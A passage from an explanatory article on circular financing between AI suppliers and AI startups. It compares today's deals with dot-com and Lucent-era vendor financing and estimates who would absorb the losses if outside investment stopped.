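Critics can reasonably object to the ratio on the grounds that outside investors may have invested because the suppliers did. Burkart and Ellingsen's theory supports this objection. In the example with the $20 million of goods, the bank lent $60 million but would have lent only $40 million without the supplier, so counting all $60 million as independent money overstates the independent amount by half. Burkart and colleagues also found that firms with credit from suppliers could borrow from relatively uninformed lenders, who seemed to treat the suppliers' willingness to lend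 as a good sign.

It is reasonable to follow a better-informed investor if that investor is trying to make money on the shares. But a supplier also makes money on the sales. The cloud company in the opening example spent $520 million on its tenth of the startup, so it breaks even if the startup is worth only $5.2 billion. An outside investor is badly mistaken to treat the deal as a sign that a well-informed company values the startup at $10 billion.

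Nvidia's investments are a particularly weak signal about any one startup. According to PitchBook research that Axios cites, Nvidia invests in several AI developers because it doesn't mind which of them wins as long as they buy its chips. A press release published by Brookfield, an asset manager, says Nvidia is also bringing long-term investors together to "independently underwrite" AI infrastructure, which means judging the risks for themselves. They may do that carefully, but investors Nvidia has gathered are a poorer check on it than investors who came on their own.

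Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that most institutional investors would "effectively index" the circular economy of the big AI companies, meaning they would buy a bit of everything. An investor who does that isn't checking whether any particular startup is overpriced.

Some outsiders clearly considered the price. Anthropic's listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion expected earlier, and OpenAI has cut the valuation it is seeking to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). But neither the listing nor the May round can show what outsiders alone would have paid for Anthropic, because suppliers bought shares in both.

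## What happens when outside money stops

Outside investors supply much of the money that AI startups spend on computing. If they stop, the steps that raised everyone's figures run backwards:

1. The startup can't raise its next round, so it cuts its biggest bill, which is usually computing.
2. The supplier loses those sales. It has already bought the machines, so its costs hardly change and most of the lost revenue comes straight out of profit.
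3. The supplier writes down its shares in the startup.
4. The supplier's own shareholders expect slower growth and pay a lower multiple of its remaining sales.

When outside money stops, a supplier in a circular deal loses both a customer and its stake in the startup, while a company that only sold computing to the startup or a fund that only bought shares would lose just one of these.

Suppose the startup in the running example fails when its credits run out. The cloud company then loses $400 million in yearly sales and writes its $2 billion stake down to zero. The $6 billion of market value that the deal supported disappears, although the cloud company spent only $520 million.

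The lower multiple can do more damage than either of these losses. With m for the old multiple of sales, ΔR for the lost yearly sales, ΔS for the write-down, Δm for the fall in the multiple and R for the sales that remain:

loss in market value = m × ΔR + ΔS + Δm × R

If the cloud company has $10 billion of other yearly sales and its price-to-sales multiple falls from ten to nine, its shareholders lose $4 billion from the lost sales, $2 billion from the write-down and $10 billion from the lower multiple. Most of the loss then comes from investors putting a lower value on sales to customers unconnected to the startup.

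### Losses from the dot-com deals

Yahoo sold most of its advertising for cash, so it suffered mainly through lost sales. Its revenue fell 35%, from $1.11 billion in 2000 to $717 million in 2001. Internet companies probably caused most of the decline. If they supplied 40% of revenue in 2000, as the estimate cited earlier suggests, and 20% to 25% in 2001, as Yahoo's finance chief expected, their spending fell by $265 million to $300 million, or around 70% of the total decline.

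Amazon lost both as an investor and as a seller of services. Its accounts for 2000 show $305 million as its share of the losses of companies it partly owned, and another $143 million of net losses that included write-downs of its stakes. The total, $448 million, was about 2.7 times the $167 million of service revenue it earned that year, mostly from partners. Besides living.com, Amazon lost Pets.com, another company it partly owned, which announced in November that it was closing.

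News Corporation paid $50 a share for part of its stake in WebMD in December 1999, and a year later the price was below $10. But when the two companies cut back their alliance, News Corporation no longer had to provide the $300 million of foreign advertising it had promised. A supplier that pays in kind over ten years may still have much of its payment left to deliver when the deal goes wrong.

AOL Time Warner reported a net loss of $98.7 billion for 2002, after write-downs of about $100 billion. Nearly all of the write-downs were of goodwill, the amount a company pays for another beyond the value of its identifiable assets. AOL had bought Time Warner with its own highly priced shares. Circular advertising deals helped to support the price of those shares, but they don't account for most of the loss. The revenue that the company later removed from its accounts was $1.26 billion, about 1%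 of the write-downs.

### Lucent, Nortel and Cisco

Telecom equipment makers mostly lent their customers money instead of buying shares in them. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, puts Lucent's commitments to customers at $8.1 billion, or 24% of its yearly revenue. Nortel had committed $3.1 billion, of which $1.4 billion was outstanding, and Cisco had committed $2.4 billion. Lucent was the most aggressive lender of the group, according to Tech Monitor.

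Many of the borrowers were new local phone companies that competed with the old Bell monopolies. They had to build networks before they had many customers, so they needed new money every year. Tunguz writes that billions of dollars were available to them in January 2001 and none in April. Between 2000 and 2003, 47 of them went bankrupt.

Lucent had promised Winstar, one of these companies, up to $2 billion. In the spring of 2001 Winstar missed its payments. Lucent gave it several extensions over a week and a half, then refused to lend a final $90 million. Winstar filed for bankruptcy, and Lucent wrote off $700 million.

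Lucent also had to return $188 million that Winstar had paid it about four months before the bankruptcy. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2009. The courts found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it didn't yet need so that Lucent could report the sales.

Lucent set aside $2.2 billion for bad debts and customer loans in fiscal 2001 and $1.3 billion in fiscal 2002. It recovered a net $223 million in fiscal 2003, mainly because some customers settled debts that it had given up on. The remaining loss of $3.3 billion is about 40% of the $8.1 billion it had committed, but that loss also includes ordinary unpaid bills.

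Lucent tried to get out of lending as fast as it could. It cut its commitments to $5.3 billion by the end of September 2001, according to Internet News' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel*, and a spokesman said the big carriers it now focused on didn't need financing. By early 2002 the commitments were down to $2.5 billion (Internet News' *Lucent Looks For Rebound*).

Lucent's revenue fell from about $38 billion in 1999 to about $12 billion in 2002. Part of that decline came from spinning off two large divisions, Avaya and Agere. Another part was revenue that Lucent should not have reported in the first place. The SEC charged it with manipulating $1.15 billion of revenue in fiscal 2000, partly by counting equipment as sold when distributors still had it and could return it.

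The loans made a bad situation worse, but a supplier's dependence on telecom carriers seems to have mattered more than how much it had lent them. Internet News attributes an 18% drop to the end of financed sales, but doesn't make clear which figure dropped. Nortel had committed to lend less than half as much as Lucent, yet its revenue also fell by more than 60% between 2000 and 2002. Cisco sold much more to ordinary businesses, and its revenue fell only 15% between fiscal 2001 and 2002.

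### Why a loan fails differently

A startup never has to buy back its shares, so if the one in the running example has a bad year, it can shrink, use its credits slowly and wait. If it had borrowed the $800 million instead, it would have to make payments on fixed dates. Missing one would put it in default, and its other lenders might then demand their money too. A loan can therefore bring about the failure that the lender fears, which may be why Lucent kept granting extensions.

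Lenders do better than shareholders once a company has failed, because they get paid first. Suppose the cloud company lent the startup $800 million to buy computing at list price and recovered 20 cents on the dollar. It would write off $640 million. But the computing cost it only $320 million to supply, and it got $160 million back, so its actual loss would be $160 million. With shares it would probably lose the whole $320 million. (This leaves out the $200 million of cash in the original deal.)

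In exchange for that risk, a shareholder can make many times its money. Amazon's gains on Anthropic show how much a lender gives up. Even at the 9% rate on the notes that Broadcom accepts, a lender would need about eight years to double its money.

AI suppliers have exposures of both kinds. Broadcom's notes are loans, and the $7.2 billion in unpaid bills that OpenAI owed Microsoft at the end of September 2026 was in effect a loan too. Nvidia's and Broadcom's guarantees work like loans that nobody has drawn yet.

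### Who would run short of money?

Anthropic has to pay its suppliers a minimum whether or not it uses the computing, but its customers have committed to far less. Kahn reports that businesses that pay by usage supplied about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and that many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June its customers had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, while Anthropic's minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft alone come to $276.2 billion. The company has been offering customers discounts for signing multi-year contracts they can't cancel.

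Suppose investors stopped funding Anthropic and it also lost half its revenue. At the third-quarter pace, it would have about $34 billion of revenue a year, but $69.8 billion of commitments would come due in the year from October 2026. That is a gap of about $36 billion before salaries and other costs. Anthropic had $146.7 billion available at the end of September, including undrawn credit, and raised another $117.6 billion when it listed its shares, so it could get through that year without breaking a contract. It would have more trouble later, when most of its $895.4 billion of commitments fall due.

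OpenAI is probably more exposed. It had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 and has since committed to very large purchases from Microsoft and Amazon. Another $35 billion of Amazon's investment depends on OpenAI reaching certain milestones or listing its shares, and a slump in AI shares would make a listing much harder.

The earlier estimate that OpenAI contributes about 9% of Microsoft's operating income assumed an average profit margin. Microsoft could lose more in a sudden stop, because it would still own the machines and have to write off their cost over time. If OpenAI bought nothing and Microsoft found no other customers, Microsoft's quarterly operating income would fall by nearly all of the $10 billion that OpenAI brings in, or 22%.

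By the same calculation, losing Anthropic could cost Amazon between 10% and 35% of its operating income, assuming Anthropic spends between $2.8 billion and $9.9 billion a quarter on Amazon's cloud. Both estimates are worst cases, since idle machines use less electricity and other customers would rent some of them.

Amazon could also report large losses on its Anthropic stake without spending any cash. The stake was worth up to $193 billion at the price of Anthropic's May funding round. A 10% fall would erase up to $19 billion, or two-thirds of Amazon's third-quarter operating income. Some of that loss would not reduce reported profit, because Amazon holds part of the stake as convertible notes.

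### Debt and guarantees

The large cloud companies are very profitable, but they have been spending more than they earn. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*). Amazon expected to invest about $220 billion in 2026, so it could close a gap of that size by cutting its investment by about a fifth. That would help Amazon but hurt Nvidia and everyone else who supplies data centers.

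Borrowing fills much of the gap. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). In the United States, debt issued for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's November stability report. A Chinese summary of that report, 樊's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), says that chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of chips used as loan collateral and often own shares in the borrowers. The Fed concluded that the chipmakers could lose much more in a downturn than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest.

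Published totals for promises that companies don't record as debt are much larger. The Fed counted more than $3 trillion at seven technology companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) counted more than $4 trillion at eight. Both totals include leases on buildings that the companies intend to use, so they are not estimates of possible losses. The ECB's group also includes both Anthropic and its main suppliers. If the ECB's total covers what Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft, part of it is money that members of the group have promised to pay one another.

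ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić warned in the foreword to the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing was making "intrinsic demand hard to gauge". ECB staff argued that when a chipmaker finances its customers, both sides' earnings prospects look better than they otherwise would, because the demand a company reports depends partly on its own decisions to lend or invest. This is true even if every price in the deal is fair.

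The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is more likely to spread. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said in a speech that month that unrecorded AI financing obligations could magnify losses, and that complicated financing could make it harder for investors to tell who would bear them (EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026)). The biggest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-center developers and others involved in this financing (EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026)).

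None of the three predicts a collapse. The ECB accepts that the cloud companies' earnings have broadly kept up with expectations so far, and the Bank of England found that this autumn's swings in share prices had little effect on other markets.

### What could absorb the losses

Today's suppliers have far more profit to absorb losses than the equipment makers had. Tunguz puts Lucent's operating cash flow for fiscal 2000 at $304 million, so its loan commitments equaled almost 27 years of cash flow at that rate. Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion in one quarter. If OpenAI defaulted on the whole first phase of the Ohio site and the buildings sold for 70% of their guaranteed value, Nvidia would owe $31.5 billion, or about half of that quarter's profit. But a default on that scale would probably come in a slump, when Nvidia's profit would be much lower.

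| | Lucent, 2000 | Nvidia, 2026 | Amazon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised to customers | $8.1 billion of financing | A guarantee of up to $105 billion | Up to $50 billion more for Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Available to absorb losses | $304 million of operating cash flow in a year | $65.3 billion of net profit in a quarter | $28.1 billion of operating income in a quarter, but negative free cash flow |
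| What it has if the customer fails | A claim on a bankrupt phone company | A claim on OpenAI for whatever it paid out | Its own machines, which it can rent to someone else |

The last row shows an important advantage for cloud companies. Lucent had delivered its equipment and had to go to court to seek payment from customers. A cloud company keeps its machines, so it can offer them to another customer the next day.

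How much another customer would pay for the machines depends on why the first customer left. If a single startup fails while computing is scarce, its supplier may lose almost nothing. If investors stopped funding AI startups in general, many machines would become available at once, and the remaining buyers could bargain for lower prices. The supplier's healthy customers would then pay less too, as their contracts came up for renewal.

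Chips also lose value quickly. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, points out that demand eventually caught up with the telecom networks of the 1990s, although many of the companies that built them did not survive. Owners of AI chips can't wait ten years for customers, as fiber owners could, because newer chips do the same work for less.

The accounts may not show this loss of value until late. Microsoft and Google spread the cost of their servers over six years, according to Tunguz, up from about three before 2020. Amazon went from six years back to five in 2025. Suppose a cloud company bought $10 billion of chips for one startup, and the startup failed three years later, when the chips were worth $2 billion. On a six-year schedule, the chips would still be on the books at $5 billion, so the company would report a $3 billion loss. On a five-year schedule, the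 loss would be $2 billion, because the company would already have recorded the other $1 billion as an expense.

Nobody knows which depreciation schedule for AI chips is right. Tunguz cites an estimate that heavily used chips last only one to three years, but that is hard to reconcile with how much customers still pay for older ones. A shortage keeps old chips valuable, so their resale value also depends on continued outside money.

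### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

AI shares fell sharply twice in November 2026. The S&P 500 lost 4.4% after midterm voters backed limits on data centers, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Two weeks later, the Nasdaq fell 10% in its worst week since March 2020, according to NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell 23% that week. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, then dropped more than 8% on the second.

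The main index of American chip shares rose 97% in the first half of 2026, according to the July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). By November 25 it had fallen more than 43% from its June peak, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *AI股早盘暴跌后反弹 债务融资风险成焦点* (2026). It was still roughly 10% higher than in January.

Several of the causes had little to do with circular deals. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September for the first time in over three years. Higher rates make data centers more expensive to finance and future profits worth less today. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and promised tougher regulation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a suspected affair with a woman believed to be a Chinese spy. The shares jumped when the board reinstated him on November 23, which suggests his departure had caused a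 good part of the fall.

Nvidia's sales had not fallen either. In the same week that its shares lost 23%, the company reported that its quarterly revenue had doubled. In the formula above, the multiple fell while sales were still growing.

Bond prices give more evidence about circular deals. Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave and has promised to buy its unused capacity, yet CoreWeave's bonds were yielding almost 18% in late November. Lenders evidently didn't think Nvidia's support made the bonds safe, though higher interest rates and worries about CoreWeave's own debts would also have pushed the yield up.

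The clearest evidence comes from the July morning when Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% on reports that it might back OpenAI, including with a $250 billion guarantee. Nvidia was worth around $5 trillion, so reports of this circular deal cut its value by about $225 billion, nearly as much as the entire guarantee. Axios reported that the cost of insuring Nvidia's debt had its biggest intraday rise since that insurance began trading actively the previous November. Investors can't have expected Nvidia to lose the full $250 billion, but they may have taken the news as a sign that OpenAI couldn't pay for its plans without help, which would make Nvidia's future sales less certain.

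Funding continued through the autumn, so that period doesn't show what happens when it stops. Anthropic raised a record sum in the same week that the Nasdaq fell 10%. The first cutback may come from a supplier rather than from outside investors. Croucher reports that Nvidia now intends to be "disciplined and selective" about supporting the companies that buy its chips.
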